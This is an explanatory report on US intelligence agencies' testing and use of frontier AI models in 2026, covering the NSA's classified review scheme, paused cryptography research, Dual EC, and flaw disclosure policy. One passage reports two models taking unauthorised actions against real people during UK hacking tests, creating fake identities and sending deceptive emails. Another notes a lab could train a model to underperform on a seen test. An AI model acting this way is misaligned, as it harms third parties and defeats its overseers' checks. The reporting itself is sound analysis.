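The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave intelligence, defence and energy officials 120 days, until early October, to begin "joint AI data and model exchanges" for work that several agencies have in common. Sharing could keep agencies from building the same tool separately, and would let them learn from each other's tests.

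Sharing trained models could also weaken limits on which agencies may see certain data. Only the NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center have access to Section 702 data. If one of them trained a model on that data and shared the model, another agency might extract information it could not have searched for. The exchanges must follow "applicable authorities", but the memorandum does not address whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data. That question also affects deletion, because agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years. Removing one person's messages from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a database.

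An agency's prompts can be secret because they may reveal whom it is investigating. If the model runs on the lab's computers, the lab can log the prompts unless the contract forbids it. If the model runs inside a government network, the agency can keep the logs to itself. For example, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. That guidance does not cover national security systems, where protection depends on contracts and classification rules. Classified prompts are unlikely to end up in a public model, because a lab could not lawfully move them to uncleared staff or ordinary servers. A lab can still learn from government use, because its cleared engineers see where the model fails and the Pentagon can give it test data.

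## Secret testing of AI models by the NSA

An agency can also learn what a model can do before the lab releases it. Civilian testers at CAISI have examined unreleased models since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA director the main decision in a second, partly classified testing scheme, so the NSA now judges products that it also uses.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump almost signed a stricter version of the executive order. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have let labs give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, which the final order cut to 30.

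The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to build a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and fix the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian agency that protects government networks. A lab can then ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose which "trusted partners" will get the model early.

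Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to 40 banks, hospitals and software companies on 1 May. The government can have it from 1 April, 30 days earlier. Because that period ends when the partners get the model, which can be before the public does, a bank on the list might spend the whole summer fixing weaknesses that a bank off the list cannot yet use the model to find. The order does not require officials to reach a result within the 30 days, and it sets no consequence for a bad one. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

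Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The order, however, forbids reading its testing section as authorising a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models. This gives labs limited protection because it restricts only what officials can base on that section. They could still hold back a model under another power, such as export controls. A lab also cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

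### What happened to CAISI's results

CAISI's agreements with labs were voluntary too. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It could not stop a launch, but its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does most of its work in the open. Late in 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In 2025, CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them and described the work publicly.

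On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd cited the article in a letter about the reported halt to CAISI's publications, asking two White House officials to let it publish its research "to the extent possible". It is unclear whether they agreed, or how broad the reported halt was. CAISI did keep a role, since VandeHei reports that labs took their findings on encryption to both CAISI and the NSA.

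Budd's examples of useful publications were CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. CAISI needs no agreement to test these models because DeepSeek releases them as open weights, which anyone can download and run. If CAISI published only evaluations like these, an American hospital could read about the security flaws in a Chinese model but not those in the American model it might buy.

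Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open than the NSA. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the institute disclosed in the summer of 2026 that two American models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. The models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. A government tester can evidently publish embarrassing results about American models without giving attackers usable instructions.

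### The private rulebook

On 4 August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to present the framework that the June order had called for. The companies accepted it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with the meeting.

Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. Under the framework, labs should submit models that are almost ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and even the lab's own employees have limited access. Limiting employees' access could disrupt work at a lab whose researchers use their newest model every day. It could also improve safety, because labs often use unreleased models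 internally before anyone outside has examined them.

A group of officials from different agencies is to run the review, but the order gives the key decision to the NSA director. A lab that disagrees with a result might therefore not know whom to ask to change it.

Smaller labs have a different complaint. Only a few companies were in the discussions of the framework, and it seems to leave out open-weight models. This spares the makers of those models a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also makes little sense as a safety rule, because a lab can withdraw a closed model after someone finds a dangerous ability in it but cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

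Critics with differing views on AI regulation want the rules made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stronger AI rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies know "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would establish civilian oversight of frontier AI, wants the work done in an agency where the public can see and question it.

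Defense One reported that by late August the NSA was holding extensive discussions with leading developers. Deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name the companies or confirm that any lab had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean an ordinary subscription, a copy inside a government network or a model on loan for testing, and a lab could agree to one without the others.

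### The encryption findings

Websites, banks and messaging apps mostly rely on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Both are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems take too long to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers multiply to give a known number. A big enough quantum computer could solve them, so governments have been preparing to switch to *post-quantum* encryption, which relies on different mathematics.

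In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of today's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. VandeHei adds that the labs have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

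The public had already had a confusing week by the time of the statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced an unrelated result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards that outside cryptographers judged impractical. On 2 December the NSA urged those who run national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The text quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) refers to "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed to the government, but does not identify them. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

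Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details. He told readers to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger as bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

Meanwhile, reporters were learning that some of the research had stopped. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times described a request from the NSA on 3 December. VandeHei published his account three days after the Times. Reuters followed with more detail in a story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

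| Account | Who asked for a pause | Which labs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, through Faisal | The NSA | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks before 3 December |
| VandeHei | The Trump administration | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though perhaps not all complied | After private talks that began in the summer |
| Reuters, in Geo News | The NSA | All three paused | Anthropic since October, Google in November; no month for OpenAI |

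All three accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they come from different newsrooms and agree that the government asked for a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman came close to confirming the request in a podcast broadcast on 6 December, when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

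On 8 December the agency told Axios, "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It added that it was helping the labs defend their models, research and staff against foreign spies. The denial could be true even if the NSA had asked for a pause, because stopping work in one field need not slow AI as a whole. DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for one. The statement Lotz quotes also does not mention the stricter rules that Reuters had reported a day or so earlier.

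Under those rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, labs would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant the rules as formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances normally require US citizenship, and one source said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work. If officials classified research that a lab had begun for its own purposes, most of the lab's directors could also lose the right to read it.

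The June order lets labs lend the government models that are near release, but it contains no procedure for stopping research. If the labs paused research because the NSA asked, they did so outside the published scheme, and the government has not publicly given a legal basis for the request.

VandeHei also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, but this is much less certain. He does not name the models or give dates or reasons, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the claim. He might be including the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models, but those worked through export law and would account for only one case. The order gives nobody the power to reject a model, so if the claim is confirmed, the actual system is stricter than the published one.

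### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA faced a similar problem when academics began to rival its codebreakers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea behind most modern internet encryption, and three researchers at MIT developed RSA the next year. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that speakers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman presented two students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the legal risk.

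In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions whose creators had applied for patents, then lifted both after public protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, therefore had to persuade researchers or ask Congress for a new law. He took the dispute to the public, which was unusual for an NSA director. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group.

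The members included the NSA's general counsel, as well as Hellman and George Davida, a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. If the two sides disagreed, a five-member committee could give advice, with three members drawn from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Davida dissented because he opposed any such restraint on private research.

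Some researchers took part and others refused. The NSA seldom asked for changes, and the practice faded during the 1980s without a formal end. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, which Xerox had sent it for review. Merkle was one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Somebody passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The 1981 scheme was weak, but researchers knew its terms, could ignore the NSA's advice and had somewhere to take disagreements. No such terms are public for the 2026 request. The agency also has more influence now. In 1981, hundreds of people could do the mathematics with little more than paper and a university salary. The research that worries the NSA today needs models that only a few companies have, so a request to three of them can stop much of that research in the United States.

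That influence does not extend abroad. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reported that industry and outside experts expected research controls to harm national security.

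One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be two-thirds of that lead, but the comparison probably overstates the loss, because the 90 days refer to models' general ability and the pause affected only one field. China would catch up in code-breaking only if its labs were working on it and making progress.

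### When the tester is also a customer

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, joining tends to become expected, and a company that stays out faces informal pressure and a worse reputation. The NSA can apply more pressure than most testers because it also uses the labs' models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

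Suppose an NSA official asks a lab to delay a model for four weeks. The lab's managers doubt that the model is dangerous and estimate that the delay would cost $80 million in sales. They also think there is a 10% chance that refusing would anger the government enough to cost the lab $2 billion in contracts and in sales to customers who want to avoid trouble. The expected loss from refusing is $200 million, so the lab agrees to the delay. The official made no threat and may not have thought of one. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon makes the 10% estimate plausible.

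The June memorandum on national security adds to this pressure with its instruction to drop companies that repeatedly resist its policies. The list of trusted partners adds to it too, because the government helps choose them and they might include some of the lab's largest customers.

The labs' reported compliance does not prove that they felt forced. They might have stopped the research because they agreed that it was dangerous, and Altman's remarks suggest that he agreed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab complied because it agreed with the NSA or because it feared the agency. If a few labs publicly refused and suffered no bad consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

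The agency's interest as a customer could also make its tests too lenient. The June memorandum tells agencies to get the best models to their staff without delay, and an agency that wanted a model quickly might give a safety problem less weight than CAISI would. A model that breaks into networks easily is a danger to the public but also a useful tool for spies. The order lets the parties agree on limits to how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but it does not require a ban on using it for espionage. The NSA also has to decide whether to report software flaws or keep them for spying, and a strong new model could help it find many more.

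### What needs to stay secret

Some secrecy is clearly justified. If the labs had published their methods in the summer, attackers could have tried to use them before banks and governments had changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Spies might also steal the research, which VandeHei reports is one of intelligence officials' fears. Test questions need protection too, because a lab that had seen a hacking test could train a model to do badly on it.

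The government's December warning shows that officials can disclose a danger without explaining how to exploit it. They told the public which way to move but kept the mathematics secret. The warning was handled poorly, but clearer wording might have prevented much of the alarm without revealing anything to an attacker.

These arguments do not justify keeping the rules of the testing scheme secret. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish what a driver must be able to do. Similarly, the government could publish the kinds of hacking ability that make a model "covered", who decides, how long the decision takes and how a lab can object. Ropes & Gray points out that labs may not know beforehand whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

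Without a published standard, a lab cannot show that officials treated it more harshly than a rival, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are too lenient with a favoured supplier. The government could also publish yearly totals of models tested, releases delayed and requests to stop research. The totals would reveal almost nothing about any particular weakness, but they would show whether the "several" rejected models VandeHei mentions exist.

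### Outside audits under the White House accord

The administration has promised a second kind of check. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

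Outside auditors could provide some of what the NSA's tests lack by working to a published standard, returning every year and examining more than hacking. They could also check whether a lab keeps its promises about who can use an unreleased model. But the labs choose and pay them, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies' financial auditors have the same conflict, which is why American law gives a public board the power to inspect and punish them. AI audits will need similar oversight, and someone outside the lab will have to read the results.

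Jay Clayton, who supervises the NSA, chairs the task force behind the deadlines. When the encryption findings became public, he reminded the labs that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly, according to Caputo and colleagues. The auditors will examine the companies but not the agency. If an auditor asked why a lab had shelved a model, the lab might have to answer that the reason was classified.

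## Agencies that both protect and break into computer systems

The NSA protects some networks and breaks into foreign ones. These jobs conflicted long before it began testing AI models that it also uses, because both sets of networks often run the same software. When its staff find a flaw in that software, they can report it to the maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. Keeping it secret leaves American banks and hospitals that use the software open to attack by anyone else who finds the flaw.

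The agency's advice on security raises the same problem. Codebreakers make good advisers because they know better than almost anyone which encryption is sound. But they also gain when other people choose encryption they can break.

### A random-number generator with a secret key

Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess. A computer gathers a little true randomness and stretches it with a program called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, its *state*, and uses it at each step to calculate an output and the next state. Some outputs travel openly over the internet while others become secret keys, so an eavesdropper must not be able to work out the state from an output.

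Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA supplied, uses two fixed constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary whole numbers can show how it works. Suppose the constants are 5 and 10, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If the state is 7, the output is 5 to the power of 7, which leaves 17. The next state is 10 to the power of 7, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper sees the 17 but not the 14.

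Whoever chose the constants may know that 5 cubed leaves 10. They can then cube the output, 17, which leaves 14, the next state. From that state they can run the generator themselves and predict the next output, 13, and every output after it. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret exponent by trial and error. Dual EC's numbers are at least 256 bits long, so an outsider had no practical way to find the link between P and Q, but a designer who derived one constant from the other would know it from the start.

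### How Dual EC became a standard

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q could have come from an open method, which would have made a secret link between the constants much harder to create. But he said the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC*, a history by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), includes the emails and quotes a draft in which Kelsey admits to reaching the limit of his competence and asks for help from "one of the NSA guys".

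Researchers warned NIST before it adopted the standard. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that Dual EC's outputs were measurably biased, and two researchers in the Netherlands improved the attack in May. NIST approved Dual EC in June anyway. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly how P and Q could hide a back door. NIST replied to one critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Lack of evidence was the wrong test, because a careful spy would leave none.

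Two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company, described the back door in a patent application in January 2005, and Bernstein and colleagues show that the NSA knew of it by that April. In March 2007 NIST changed the standard, which made the back door easier to use, as Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state.

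Few engineers would have chosen Dual EC, since it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But the security company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied ever entering a contract intending to weaken its products.

Outside researchers found a weakness early on in Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST had adopted as part of a standard. NIST acted seven years after adopting it, prompted by newspaper reports on classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden. The memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013, days after the reports, and formally removed it from the standard in 2015.

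Bernstein and others later tested whether the back door worked in real products. They did not know the secret link, so they replaced the constants with their own. Using a small research cluster, they recovered the keys to an encrypted connection in under three seconds with one version of BSAFE and in about an hour with another. These tests show that someone with the secret could have used the back door, but not that the NSA kept the secret.

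Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC only for its own use and had told NIST that others could choose different constants. If so, it is hard to see why the NSA would have paid RSA to make Dual EC the default. NIST's rules also barred certification of products that used different constants.

### A back door that somebody else took over

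Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own value of Q. It meant to pass the output through a second, safer generator, but a bug caused the software to skip that step. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced Q in 2012, which let whoever held the matching secret decrypt traffic that customers thought was private.

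Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had added Dual EC at the Pentagon's urging and that investigators linked the 2012 change to Chinese hackers. If that is right, a weakness promoted by American officials helped a foreign government spy on users of American equipment. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, the NSA said in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later told the office it could not find the report.

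### What the 2014 review changed at NIST

In 2014 NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how NIST made encryption standards. The committee then told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and record how it dealt with comments. It said NIST could still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the reviewers could not end the relationship.

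In 2016 NIST adopted a written process in which it explained its dealings with the NSA and committed to more openness. The way it chose post-quantum encryption is better evidence of change. NIST opened a public competition that year, received 82 proposals and let researchers around the world attack them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST dropped SIKE, and in 2024 it published its first three post-quantum standards.

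The competition did not end the suspicion. Daniel Bernstein, who had entered it, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's role in it. NIST is also still legally required to consult the NSA. But when the NSA urged a faster switch to post-quantum encryption in December 2026, engineers could judge the standards by years of public attacks on them rather than rely on the agency's word.

The White House order gives NIST only a consulting role on the NSA's classified benchmark for AI models. There is no evidence that anyone has rigged the benchmark, but because it is classified, independent researchers cannot examine it as Shumow and Ferguson examined Dual EC.

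### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A few executives knew about the operation, but most employees did not, including Hans Bühler, a salesman who spent nine months in an Iranian prison on suspicion of spying.

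Journalists at the Washington Post and the public broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland exposed the ownership in February 2020. That November, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about it since 1993 and had later benefited from the operation. The delegation judged the cooperation lawful but criticised the service for keeping it from the ministers in charge until late 2019. Parliament had the power to investigate throughout, but did so only after journalists began reporting on the operation, half a century after the purchase.

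### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The US government decides what to do with newly found software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it set up in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies did not follow the process properly for the first three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the site that only the NSA was then reviewing the flaws it knew of, and that it did so internally.

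Ten departments and agencies sit on the board under its revised 2017 charter, and nobody from outside the government has a seat. Some members, such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, have mainly civilian concerns. Others, such as the CIA and the Defense Department (including the NSA), also want flaws to use in their own operations. The NSA also runs the secretariat.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and they have five days to object. If they cannot agree, they vote. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the same flaw.

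Under the charter, members should consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether other methods would give the same result. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign allies. The policy favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw. But Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate such risks, because they often do not know where other companies have reused their code.

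Flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or received from a foreign government on similar terms, are exempt from the vote. The agency must tell the other members how many flaws it has left out. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to several buyers will normally insist on a non-disclosure agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already have.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the only published count, which is 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 that the board had kept in earlier years. It does not give the number kept. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If the 29 new ones were 90% of that year's total, the board kept about three. That would fit an estimate by Jason Healey, a researcher at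 Columbia University, in Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) that the NSA's stock numbered in the dozens.

Withholding even a few flaws can do great harm. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in early 2017, after losing control of its hacking tools. In May that year, North Korean hackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The published count would include that flaw as a disclosure without showing how long the agency had kept it.

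Congress requires a public count every year, along with the number of flaws that makers have fixed, but the intelligence agencies say they do not collect the number fixed. Congress wrote the reporting requirement into law but not the process itself, so a president can change how the board decides as long as the intelligence committees are told.

### When models find flaws in bulk

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the NSA was also trying the model on Microsoft's software. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described offensive use. The agency can therefore use the results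 of a single search to protect systems or to break into them.

The board would struggle to handle this volume under its procedure. If agencies found 2,000 flaws in a year, members disagreed about a quarter of them, and each disagreement took an hour to settle, the board would have to meet for about ten hours every week. It might then leave most decisions to the agency that found the flaw, which in many cases would be the NSA. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process should change because of the expected surge.

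Bulk discovery also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, about three in four would still be secret after five years. If rivals with similar models found half of the remaining flaws each year, only about 3% would last that long. The 50% is an assumption, but the rate seems likely to rise because several labs now sell strong models, and other models can probably find a flaw that one model finds easily.

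*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery of flaws could leave governments with fewer ways into their targets. Agencies may respond by keeping more flaws secret, since each will be useful for less time. An agency that fears a shortage has a reason to vote against disclosure just when disclosure becomes more valuable to everyone else.

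But telling the maker about a flaw doesn't fix it. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who discovered that an AI agent can find an unfixed flaw if it knows roughly where to look, so even a hint is now dangerous. An agency that sent 500 reports to a few volunteers in one week could leave the users of their software worse off for a while. It would do better to report the most dangerous flaws first, with proposed fixes.

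Attackers never use most software flaws. The security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks using only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the same rate as for flaws in general. A board short of time could therefore release most flaws automatically and debate only the few that matter to spies or hospitals.

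### The clearinghouse

The June 2026 order also directed the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and others, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to collect and check reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the civilian agency CISA as partners (White House, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not explained who would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data.

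According to Cybersecurity Dive, vulnerability reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by a Carnegie Mellon University research institute that has coordinated disclosures for decades. In September CISA announced a move to a newer version (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). Moussouris warned that the institute had too few analysts and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, saw value in a government service to tell operators which fixes matter most.

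Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Whether a flaw enters the process seems to depend on who found it and the terms on which the government learned of it.

| How the flaw comes to light | Does it enter the disclosure process? |
|---|---|
| NSA staff or contractors find it with a lab's model | It should, because the process covers flaws that the government and its contractors discover |
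| The NSA finds it while testing a lab's unreleased model | It should, unless officials treat the lab's confidentiality terms as an exception |
| A lab finds it and tells only the software's maker | No, because the government does not have it |
| A company or researcher reports it to Gold Eagle | Probably not, because the charter leaves out researchers' findings meant for rapid disclosure |

The exception for researchers' findings makes sense, because a board meeting would only delay a repair that everyone wants. But an NSA analyst who could read Gold Eagle's reports might learn of a flaw weeks before the maker fixed it, and no published rule forbids the agency from exploiting it before then. No public evidence shows that the NSA has exploited a flaw this way, or even that it can read the reports.

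Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry shared reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. Reporting to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary, so American companies that suspected similar sharing could stop. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that companies had little information about what protection they would get. A published ban on using reported flaws for spying would take some opportunities away from the NSA, but it would give companies a reason to trust the clearinghouse.

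### Britain's division of roles

Britain has kept attack and defence in one agency but put model testing elsewhere. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, contains the National Cyber Security Centre, which has advised companies and the public since 2016. In 2018 GCHQ published its own process for deciding which flaws to disclose. The centre's head chairs the most senior committee in that process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, oversees it. The American board has no comparable outside reviewer.

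The AI Security Institute, by contrast, belongs to the science ministry. It does not spy, so it has no reason of its own to keep quiet about a model's hacking ability. It is not fully separate from the intelligence agencies, because it works with GCHQ, and British intelligence reportedly got access to Mythos through the institute. But the institute's staff test the models themselves and publish results, so the public has a source of information that does not depend on those agencies.

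### One agency or two

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016. In 2019 it created a new directorate for cybersecurity, still inside the agency.

Defenders of the combined agency say that people who break into networks know best how to protect them, and that spying on foreign hackers reveals what they plan to attack. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, although it could have used the flaw for spying. It also let Microsoft credit the agency publicly. This disclosure counts in the NSA's favour, but outsiders cannot compare it with the flaws the agency kept secret.

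Critics answer that these agencies have an incentive to favor breaking in, because its benefits are easier to see. Exploiting a flaw in a foreign ministry's email produces reports for the president, but nobody can tell which hospital an early fix saved from attack. The Dual EC affair also made the NSA's honest advice less useful, because experts became less willing to trust it. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two of the agency's ciphers after experts from several countries questioned its motives, even though nobody had shown that either cipher contained a back door.

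Separation also has drawbacks. A second agency would need its own experts, who are scarce, and might learn of foreign attacks later than a combined agency would. Separation might also fail to remove the conflict between protecting systems and breaking into them. Germany created a separate cybersecurity office in 1991, but it answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees police who hack suspects' devices.

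AI weakens the case for keeping both offense and defense at the NSA, because a civilian agency can also use models that provide much of the skill needed to find flaws. People still have to judge which flaws matter and get them fixed, and CISA has lost many of the staff who did that work. But the work requires different skills from codebreaking, and the government could hire people who have them.

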